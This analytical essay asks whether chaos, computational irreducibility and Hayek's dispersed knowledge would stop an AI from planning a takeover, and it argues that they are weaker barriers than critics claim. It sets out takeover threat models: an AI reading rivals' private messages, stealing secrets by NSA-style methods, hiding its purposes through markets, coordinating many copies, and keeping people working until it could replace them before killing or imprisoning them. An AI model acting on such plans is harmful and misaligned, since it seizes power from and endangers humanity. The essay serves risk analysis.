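The success of learned models also showed that an old estimate, based on one method of learning from data, was a poor guide to what better methods could do. Lorenz and others had considered searching the records for a past day that closely resembled the present one and assuming that the weather would develop in the same way. One estimate was that this would take about 10^30 years of records. Neural networks manage with about 40 years, partly because they can apply what happened in one region to another.

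*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that learned models struggle with extremes unlike anything in their training data, and that physics models do better on record-breaking weather. This matters for strategy because a takeover would also be unprecedented.

### Have learned models broken the two-week limit?

Some learned models behave as if the limit didn't exist. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six of them by starting forecasts from conditions that differed by a thousandth of normal measurement uncertainty. In a physics model with a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. The study extended their 2023 experiment, which found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather missed this rapid early growth.

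In the new tests, small errors did not grow rapidly in Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, and neither model showed any sign of a limit, as if better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. GraphCast and several others showed faster early growth, but it came from numerical noise in the computation. The noise disappeared for two of the models when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. The physics model they used for comparison had a limit of 12 to 13 days by their measure. Chen and colleagues tested newer models designed to produce ensembles and found that these also reproduce the rapid growth of small errors poorly.

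A model can forecast well while missing the process that is supposed to limit forecasts. Selz and Craig explain that today's starting errors are so large that the growth of tiny ones hardly matters. They found no sign that the flaw harms everyday forecasts, and they expect the tiny errors to become important only once forecasters have cut starting errors to about a tenth of their current size.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that failing to reproduce the butterfly effect helps learned models forecast. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so a network learns their average effect on large weather systems without learning how quickly errors in those motions grow. To test this, the researchers trained networks on a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but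 their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on coarse data.

Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that predicts one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days and came closer to showing a butterfly effect. Some of the loss may come from accumulated errors, since the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, but the experiments still support the idea that a coarse model can predict better than a detailed one. AI Impacts suspected that this is also true of models of people.

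Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, worked out which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the starting state. Making them cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. In 61 cases where the adjustment covered 32 days, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

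Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors imposed a two-week limit, no starting state should give a good forecast for a month. They suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. If so, the lack of a butterfly effect in learned models may not be a flaw.

However, these were hindcasts, made after the weather had happened, and the method used the outcome to choose the start. Lorenz's doubling rule from the previous section shows why this matters. Suppose someone measures the starting number as 0.2, to within a thousandth. Ten steps later the number could be anything between 0 and 1, and every result in that range follows exactly from some starting number within a thousandth of 0.2. Someone who knows the result can work back to such a start, but a forecaster has no way to choose among the possible starts.

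Vonich and Hakim's hindcasts had to match the weather of the whole globe for weeks, which is harder than matching one final number. Their result is good evidence that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere closely from suitable starting conditions. But the adjusted starting conditions may also contain changes that cancel GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This suggests that much of the gain was specific to GraphCast, although it may understate how much the starting conditions had improved, because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information.

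Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average of all their adjustments to the ordinary starting states. A forecaster could apply a fixed correction like this without knowing the future, but it reduced the error by only 1–2%. They say nobody yet knows how to find the best starting states in real time. Selz and Craig consider physics models more reliable on this question. The two-week limit therefore still holds for real forecasts of daily weather, but the theoretical limit for large weather systems is less certain than it seemed a few years ago.

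### What carries over to strategy

Weather is close to a best case for prediction. Forecasters have known the main equations for more than a century, while nobody has equations for a coup or a trade war. The atmosphere also doesn't react to a published forecast, whereas governments and investors often do. Forecasters can check their predictions every day, and forty years of weather sampled every six hours gives a neural network about 58,000 snapshots of the whole globe to learn from. A strategist might see a few comparable wars in a lifetime, and may never find out what would have happened under a different plan.

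These differences make it risky to apply the figures for weather to human affairs. The two-week limit applies to storms, and a strategist can often predict much further ahead, for example that a country will have the same neighbours and roughly the same population in five years. There is also no reason to expect that each extra day of foresight about an election would take a hundred times more computing. Forecasts of human affairs could improve less with added computing because data are scarce, or improve more at first because far fewer people have worked on them with large computers.

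The way these gains arose carries over better to strategy. Where small errors grow exponentially, extra computing extends foresight slowly, and a planner may gain more from learning about the present than from thinking longer about the same reports. Access to a rival's private messages could help an AI as new wind measurements from the tropical Pacific help a forecaster. A better method could also help it, as learned models helped forecasters, even if it saw no further ahead than its opponents. If both sides can see ten days ahead but one makes half as many mistakes about day five, that side has an advantage on every decision that depends on day five.

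## What is computational irreducibility, and would it stop a planner?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running the process itself. An ideal pendulum is reducible, because a short formula gives its position after a million swings, with no need to simulate them. Weather forecasts fail partly because nobody can measure the present exactly. Wolfram argues that for many processes, even a forecaster who knew the exact present and every rule could not find such a shortcut.

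Wolfram developed the idea by studying cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule.

### Rule 30 by hand

The simplest automata have a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

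In Rule 30, what happens to a cell depends first on its left neighbour. If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when either the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell develops like this:

```
start    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
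step 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4   1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

At step 1, for example, the middle cell and its left neighbour are both black, so the middle cell turns white at step 2. It then has a black left neighbour and a white right neighbour, so it turns black again at step 3.

The left side of the pattern develops regular stripes, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on) looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about that column. He asked whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether the nth cell can be found with less than about n steps of work. Finding that cell by running the rule takes about n² cell updates. The first billion cells show no repeating cycle, and 500,025,038 of them are black.

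The question about finding the nth cell is whether Rule 30 is irreducible, and Wolfram had no proof that it is. Recent progress has mostly been on narrower questions. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the column eventually staying one colour, but not repeating in some other way. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a very simple kind of machine, which reads the binary digits of n starting with the last, would need at least 8,191 internal states to output the nth cell. That excludes some very small shortcuts, but a larger or cleverer one could still exist.

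### What is proved and what is conjectured

Wolfram's general argument rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as those of any other. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) concludes that brains and computers can't expect to find a shortcut to the outcome of such a process, because their own computations are no more sophisticated.

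The principle is a conjecture. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out in *Setting the Demons Loose* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2022) that Wolfram gives no formal proof of irreducibility and never precisely defines a step of computation.

Mathematicians have proved more about Rule 110. It turns a white cell black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell white if both its neighbours are black. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal, which means that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives explicit instructions for translating a computer program into a starting row.

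Universality makes some questions about Rule 110 undecidable. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Rule 110 can run any program, so no single method can answer every question about what it will eventually do.

But undecidability concerns questions with no time limit, and a planner has deadlines. There may be no general way to tell whether a pattern will ever appear, yet anyone can find the thousandth row by running a thousand steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that even if no single method works for every case, different methods could still give correct answers for many of them.

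Cook's original construction seemed to need exponentially many steps of Rule 110 to imitate an ordinary computer. That would have allowed a large shortcut, since anyone who wanted the answer could run the original program instead. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that the imitation is far more efficient, with a number of steps that grows only as a power of the program's running time.

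They also showed that predicting Rule 110 is "P-complete", which means that, of all the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, it is among the hardest to speed up by splitting the work among many processors. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false, even a very large number of processors could not predict Rule 110 in a time that grows roughly like a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

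An AI running as a million copies of itself can read a million documents at once, but it can't necessarily calculate a million steps of a process at once if each step needs the result of the one before. The theorem still allows smaller savings, such as a method that takes a tenth of the time, and some starting rows may be much easier than others.

Nobody has proved anything comparable about a market, an election or an ecosystem. We don't even know their rules well enough to state such a theorem.

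### How irreducibility differs from chaos

Unlike chaos, irreducibility would remain a problem even if the forecaster knew the starting state perfectly. In Rule 110, every cell is exactly black or white and the rule is known, so the only obstacle to a forecast is the time it takes to run the rule.

A process can also be chaotic and still have a shortcut. In Lorenz's doubling rule, the earlier example of chaos, the number after n steps can be found by multiplying the starting number by 2^(n−1), taking the distance to the nearest whole number, and doubling it. Starting from 0.201, the ninth step gives 256 × 0.201 = 51.456, which is 0.456 from the nearest whole number, so the answer is 0.912. Someone who knew the starting number exactly could jump to the millionth step in the same way, but the formula would be no help in predicting that step if they knew the starting number only to within a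 thousandth.

Better instruments therefore help against chaos, though slowly, and faster computers help against irreducibility. A planner needs both to predict a process that is chaotic and computationally irreducible.

### The argument against takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. Reason's review of the book replies that nobody can predict an irreducible system both accurately and efficiently, and that social dynamics, market reactions to interventions, and chains of ecological effects are all irreducible. It concludes that an AI trying to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainties as human planners, "just with more computational resources to waste on unsolvable problems".

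The review also argues that an AI could not work out its plan in isolation. It would have to experiment on the real world to improve its predictions. It would also be one actor among many, and could not fully work out in advance how markets and societies would respond to what it did.

It is plausible that nobody can calculate the exact future of a society, but the review offers no evidence that societies are irreducible in the ways that matter to a plan. One of its own examples suggests they are not. The review cites Google Maps' predictions of commute times to show that a system can predict without steering. Traffic results from the separate decisions of thousands of drivers, yet the predictions are good enough to plan a journey by.

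Wolfram's position is less reassuring than the review's. He said in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2016) that computational equivalence makes the idea of superintelligence "less plausible". In the 2023 essay, he argues that irreducibility rules out a single "apex intelligence" that dominates everything else, because some possible program would exceed any achievement one can specify. He expects an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner, but adds that this may only happen eventually and that the current tendency to centralise AI has "a certain danger".

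The argument about an apex intelligence doesn't rule out a takeover, because an AI would only have to beat the opponents that exist, not a better program that nobody has written.

Wolfram also thinks irreducibility makes AI harder to control. If an AI's behaviour is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that it will never do anything bad. In an interview with Reason's Katherine Mangu-Ward, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), he said that people could restrict an AI to actions they can predict, but it then couldn't do very much. He considered a society of AIs more stable than one AI that rules the others. Irreducibility might hinder an AI's planning, but it would also make it harder for people to check in advance what the AI will do.

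Wolfram and Yudkowsky debated these questions for about four hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in November 2024. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility, and the two came closest to a real exchange in the fourth hour, when they discussed how an AI might come to have goals. Wolfram also said that he had long been used to computers smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter too. This comparison is only partly comforting, because the natural world isn't trying to outmanoeuvre the people who live with its unpredictability, and an AI might.

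### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict without running the whole process. In his view, science and technology advance by finding them.

Several features of Rule 30 can be predicted any number of steps ahead without simulating it. The leftmost cell of the growing pattern is always black, and the stripes on the left repeat. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) also notes that if fair coin tosses set the colours of the starting row, every later cell has exactly a 50% chance of being black. This is because changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour, so the even odds carry over from each row to the next.

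In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for such pockets systematically. They grouped the cells of each of the 256 simplest automata into blocks, then looked for a way to replace each block with a single cell and for a new rule that these larger cells would follow. For every possible starting row, running the original rule and then summarising the result had to give exactly the same answer as summarising the starting row and then running the new rule.

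Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Every stretch of black groups therefore loses one group from each end at each step. A stretch of 21 black groups disappears after 11 steps of Rule 128, which correspond to 33 steps of Rule 146. Rule 128 predicts these large black regions perfectly but doesn't predict the smaller patterns.

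Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), includes a simple model of traffic. Black cells are cars, and each car moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs produces a coarser model with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A planner who wants to avoid a jam can use the coarser model and ignore the individual cars.

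The result for Rule 110 is much weaker. The pattern 01010 can appear in its starting row but never afterwards, so Israeli and Goldenfeld could define a summary that records only that pattern and is blank from the first summarised step onwards. The forecast is correct but almost useless, because the summary leaves out nearly everything of interest. Rule 110 was also the only one of the simple rules that they knew to be irreducible. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) therefore reads too much into the example when it cites Rule 110 as a system that becomes much simpler at a coarser level and suggests that prediction may simply depend on finding the right level of description.

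Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which they found no coarser version. They suspected that they lacked the computing power to find one, and argued that almost every automaton should simplify at a large enough scale. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven, looking for coarser versions that follow another of the 256 rules. They still found none for the same 16 rules, and nobody knew how to prove that a rule has no coarser version.

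Song and Grochow's search also shows how much a better method can help find a pocket. At a thousand steps a second, the older method of trying every possible summary would have needed about 10^28 years for blocks of seven. Their method ruled out bad summaries early and ran on a laptop. An AI studying a society might similarly find useful summaries that people have missed, though there may be none for the questions it needs to answer.

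Training a neural network on examples doesn't automatically find shortcuts for predicting a system. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes a network that was trained on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour and was then tested on continuing new patterns. It usually predicted the simple parts correctly but the complicated parts only roughly, and small mistakes led to larger ones. The network had about 800,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a much larger AI could find.

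### Good answers to hard problems

Most planners do not need exact summaries like Israeli and Goldenfeld's. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility, however defined, rules out only prediction that covers all cases, extends over unlimited time or is perfectly precise. No real forecast meets those standards, even in astronomy, so a process can be irreducible and still predictable enough for any practical purpose.

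Tabatabaei Ghomi even says that irreducibility leaves room for a genius who could predict a pinball's position with strikingly high accuracy. Irreducibility alone does not rule this out, but because of chaos, the genius's predictions would still fail after a dozen or so bounces.

Critics of AI risk also appeal to problems that take too long to solve exactly. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries to solve it for 100 cities. That estimate can only hold if the demon checks every route. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, notes that researchers have solved cases with as many as 85,900 cities, and have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

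Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that such hardness results usually describe the worst case, while real problems are often easier. Planners can also accept an approximate answer, use more computing power, or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that struggles to find its way can follow markings on the floor. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would need only better rules of thumb than evolution gave people to defeat humanity, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

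Some problems are hard even in typical cases, and approximate answers to them are worthless. Modern encryption depends on such problems, since a nearly correct key won't decrypt a message. But an attacker can get the secrets without solving the hard problem, as Gwern's account of the US National Security Agency shows. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the agency intercepted computers in the post to install bugs, tapped private cables between data centres, and used legal orders to obtain keys. An AI that wanted a rival's secrets could use similar methods.

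The success with delivery routes is a less reliable guide to strategy. A route's length can be measured in advance, so a computer can compare millions of routes and keep the shortest. A plan to win an election can't be scored that way until the votes are counted. Until then, a planner has to rely on a model of the voters, and if the model is wrong, it could rank the plans in the wrong order, and using more computing to search for plans would not correct the error.

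However, a planner usually needs to compute only a modest amount. To choose between two plans, it needs to know which is more likely to succeed and roughly by how much, not the full history that either would produce. It can also prefer plans whose success depends on predictable things. A company that builds a factory relies on the strength of steel and the number of workers nearby, and can ignore most of what those workers will say to one another.

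### Running the process ahead of events

Even if a process has no shortcut, a fast computer can predict it by simulating it faster than it happens, because irreducibility sets the number of steps in the calculation but not how long each step takes. Suppose a wall of tiles follows Rule 30 and changes once a day. Finding the middle tile's colour a thousand days from now takes about a million cell updates, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

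If a computer can simulate a process a thousand times faster than it happens, it can forecast a year ahead in about nine hours. A planner can then simulate several plans and choose the one with the best outcome. Weather forecasters already simulate ten days of weather in far less than ten days, although they simulate a simplified atmosphere rather than every molecule.

The method suits slow processes with few relevant parts. An epidemic that spreads over months or a law that passes through several committees leaves plenty of time for calculation. An AI could gain a real advantage over people, who would work through the same possibilities more slowly. It would still need the correct rules and a good enough picture of the present, which are harder to get for a society than for a wall of tiles.

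A planner can't run ahead of a process that is as large and fast as its own computer. In the worst case, every computation in a society's brains and chips could affect the outcome, and none has a shortcut. An AI with 1% of the society's total computing capacity would then need at least 100 days to simulate one day. An exact simulation would also have to include the AI's own computer, which is running the simulation.

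Real planners rarely face that worst case, because most of what people and computers do makes no difference to a given plan. But an opponent's thinking often affects the plan, and it can be as fast as the planner's. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a committee can work through the committee's options between meetings. If the opponent is another AI on equally fast hardware, simulating an hour of its thinking step by step would take about an hour, and by then it would have acted.

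## Can one mind gather knowledge that is tacit or scattered?

Even a planner with unlimited computing power has to learn the state of the world before simulating it. In human affairs, much of that information exists only in people's heads. A foreman knows which machine is about to break, and a sergeant knows which officers the soldiers trust. In debates over socialism, economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could collect such knowledge. Some critics of AI takeover scenarios have borrowed the argument.

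### The debate over socialist planning

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not run an economy efficiently. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't tell whether a load of steel would be worth more in a bridge or in tractors. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself and adjust them until supply matched demand.

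Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that this reply took for granted the hard part, which is gathering the knowledge. If planners already knew everyone's preferences and every available resource, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But this knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people hold.

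A committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but Hayek was more concerned with facts about particular times and places, such as which steamer is about to sail half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. Official statistics leave out most of these facts because they lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

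That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek granted that one mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result. The objection is therefore mainly about collecting the knowledge and only partly about processing it.

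Hayek also warned against reading too much into the stability of large totals. A country's output may change little from month to month, but only because people keep making adjustments, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. The temperature of a room, by contrast, is stable without anyone's effort. An economy's averages may not stay stable if an event stops people from adjusting.

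### Skills that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different difficulty, tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

Polanyi also worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. For a given angle of imbalance, the cyclist has to steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. A shipper could tell the planners about an empty hold, but a cyclist could not pass on the skill of riding by talking to them.

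### Four obstacles to a central planner

Taken together, these arguments contain four obstacles, and more computing power helps with some much more than with others.

There may be too many facts to transmit and read. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people wrote 1,000 words a day about local conditions. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 60,000 years to read one day's reports. Anthropic charges $8 for its AI model Claude Fable 5.2 to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that price, an AI could read them all for about $85 million, which a large government could afford every day. Computing power removes most of this obstacle, provided that someone records the facts. Combining them is harder. No current model can consider trillions of words at once, so an AI would have to rely on summaries,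 which can lose important detail, just as statistics can. But an AI can go back to the original reports, unlike someone who has only the statistics.

Other facts go out of date before they reach the planners. If the half-empty steamer sails at six, a report that arrives at seven is useless. Faster networks help, but the delay often comes from waiting for someone to notice something and report it. For a few decisions, even a signal travelling at the speed of light takes too long. Trading firms, for example, place their computers next to the exchange, and a drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds. The remedy is to put computing power where the facts are, which means making the decision on the spot, as Hayek recommended.

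With machine learning, computers can learn skills from examples, even when nobody can write those skills down. Such skills once seemed out of reach because programmers had to spell out every rule. A network can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs, for example, without being told how. With enough computing power and recordings, an AI can learn many skills this way. But recordings of much manual work are scarce, and more computing power can't make up for missing recordings.

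Finally, some preferences exist only when people choose. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people don't know in advance what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They find out when they have just walked five miles on a hot day and reach a café that sells it for $1.49. A computer can't retrieve an answer that doesn't exist yet, but it may be able to predict it. Davidson accepts that an AI with weather reports and past sales could forecast higher demand for cold drinks. A café owner needs to predict only total sales, so errors about individual customers largely cancel out. That averaging is lost when a plan depends on one person, such as a guard who has never considered taking a bribe and won't know whether they would until someone offers one.

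### Hayek against the robots

In its 2016 article on AI takeover, FEE argues that no one can in practice gather and assess the information behind millions of economic decisions, so an AI that tried to run the world would repeat the central planners' mistake. FEE expects a truly superintelligent AI to see this, to realise that enslaving humans would work badly and making enemies of them would be worse, and to leave them alone. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another American free-market group, later reposted the article.

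For support, the article cites *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read's short essay about the millions of people whose unplanned cooperation produces an ordinary pencil. No single person knows how to do all their jobs. But the example also works against FEE's conclusion, because anyone with enough money can buy a pencil, or a million pencils, without knowing how to do any of those jobs.

FEE's advice to a superintelligent AI is also mostly about how to govern. An AI that fully agreed with Hayek could still seize power and then leave markets in place.

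### Does AI change the economists' answer?

Economists disagree about how much of Hayek's argument still holds given modern AI. Davidson thinks nearly all of it does, for companies as well as states. In Davidson's view, an AI can collect information, meaning what people already know, but entrepreneurs create new knowledge by acting in a particular situation and noticing opportunities nobody has seen. An AI can't do this because it learns from data about the past.

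Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch, which undercuts the claim that AI can't produce anything new. Spotting a gap in a local market is a different task, but we can no longer rule it out by arguing that AI can only reproduce what is in its past data.

Davidson takes a stronger argument from the economist Murray Rothbard. A large company can tell whether one of its divisions is worth keeping because outside markets put a price on what that division uses and makes. A company that owned everything would have no such prices. Rothbard's argument doesn't depend on how clever the managers are, although a sufficiently capable planner might calculate its own substitutes for prices. Hayek thought even a single mind with all the data would need to give each resource a number that reflected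 its importance. The problem would arise only once an AI owned nearly everything, so it is an obstacle to running the world without markets but not to taking it over.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach the opposite conclusion to Davidson's about companies. A café chain with a headquarters and two local managers can illustrate their model of who should own what.

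The model has three stages. The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the income. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every possible order in which the three could join. A party that could earn a lot without the others therefore gets a larger share, and so has more reason to make an effort beforehand.

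Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and runs one café. If headquarters directs both cafés together, the effort is worth λ times as much, because the cafés can share suppliers or avoid competing with each other. If the manager works alone, it is worth only a fraction α of v. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager gains this much from the extra effort:

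- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

The first amount is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership then produces more. If a manager could earn half as much alone (α = 0.5), coordination would have to make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, and the manager can't hand that knowledge over. Then when headquarters bargains with one manager, its ownership of the other café adds nothing. Under central ownership, the manager's gain from extra effort falls from λv/6 to v/6. As long as the manager could earn something alone, this is less than the manager would gain from the same effort as the café's owner, however valuable coordination would be. The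 managers should therefore own the cafés.

AI can reverse this result by turning the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own. The original condition, λ > 1 + 3α, then applies again. AI can also let headquarters process more information. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can coordinate only K of them, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If headquarters can coordinate only ten cafés in a chain of 100 and α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 12, which is hardly realistic. If it can coordinate all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.2.

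Some companies have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The share of American retail sales held by the four largest companies rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This rise is weaker evidence for the effect of AI, because mergers contributed to it and most of it came before modern AI. Cookies and groceries are also fairly easy to describe in a database.

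An example that Davidson uses against central planning fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account about as well. General Motors had tried to send local information to its headquarters, but in a downturn in 1924 it found that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. Davidson takes this to show that a company can't plan without information from outside markets. But headquarters then got the missing figures, because the company's president, Alfred Sloan, made dealers report their sales and paid an outside firm for data on new registrations.

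Daron Acemoglu, another economist, agrees with parts of both positions. In a 2023 Project Syndicate column, he called the hope that AI could run a planned economy a "superficial critique" of Hayek, since much of the relevant knowledge can't be captured in statistics and people keep creating more of it as they adapt. But he also argued that markets may stop spreading knowledge widely if a few companies control the leading AI models and much of humanity gets its information from them. He therefore wants regulation to protect the decentralisation that Hayek valued.

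### Seizing power takes less knowledge than running an economy

The economists ask who can use resources most efficiently, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig even assume that the parties choose the owner together. An AI attempting a takeover would have a different aim, and could succeed while wasting many resources.

In his column, Acemoglu argues that the famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million Ukrainians, was not caused by a failure to calculate the right allocation of food. Stalin had enough information, and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region. A government has to know a lot about farms, transport and what people need to feed a country well, but it can seize grain knowing little more than where the grain is.

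An AI trying to seize power can also use the market as everyone else does. It could learn from prices that tin had become scarce, just as a manufacturer does. If it needed a building, it could hire an estate agent, one of Hayek's examples of someone whose living depends on local knowledge. The agent could find the building without the AI learning what the agent knows about the area. Markets also let people cooperate without knowing one another's purposes, so the AI could hide what the building was for.

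However, market prices often don't reveal the facts that matter most in a struggle for power, such as whether a garrison would obey an illegal order or whether officials would keep working for a new government. Individual soldiers and officials hold this knowledge, but they have reasons to lie about it, and some won't know what they would do until they have to choose. Hayek's argument therefore applies better to this part of a takeover than to buying supplies.

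Dispersed knowledge also matters more once the AI has won control. To keep control, the AI needs a supply of electricity, spare parts and computer chips, which depends on the daily adjustments that Hayek described. An AI that kept people at work and left markets in place could go on benefiting from their knowledge. It would have to replace those people before killing or imprisoning them.

### Copies on the spot

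Unlike any past planning board, an AI can put copies of itself where the facts are, so that the "man on the spot" has the same abilities and perhaps the same goals as the planner.

Teams of copies of one AI model can already carry out large projects. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 copies of an early version of that model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One copy led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. In an earlier project to prove the same theorem, the first attempts had failed because the copies lost track of what the others had done. The later team started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project, but no human directed it during the work.

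This coordination is impressive, but most of Hayek's problem doesn't arise in mathematics, because every relevant fact can be written down, facts don't expire, and a computer can check each step no matter who wrote it. A copy reporting on a city's mood has none of these advantages.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested more directly whether copies can pool scattered facts. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36% of the time. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time.

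The groups' failures had little to do with computing power or slow communication. Human groups make the same mistake. They settle on what everyone already knows, and either nobody mentions the decisive fact or someone does and nobody pursues it. An AI could avoid some of this by having every copy send its raw observations to one reader, but with enough copies that reader would again have too much to read at once. Sharing knowledge also takes more computation. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single copy doing equivalent work, because they duplicate background information and write messages and summaries.

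Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. When 30 of them started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Comparing reports from a thousand human informants in a city would expose many of their errors, because each person might misjudge the city differently. But a thousand copies could all misread it in the same way, and their agreement would make the planner overconfident.

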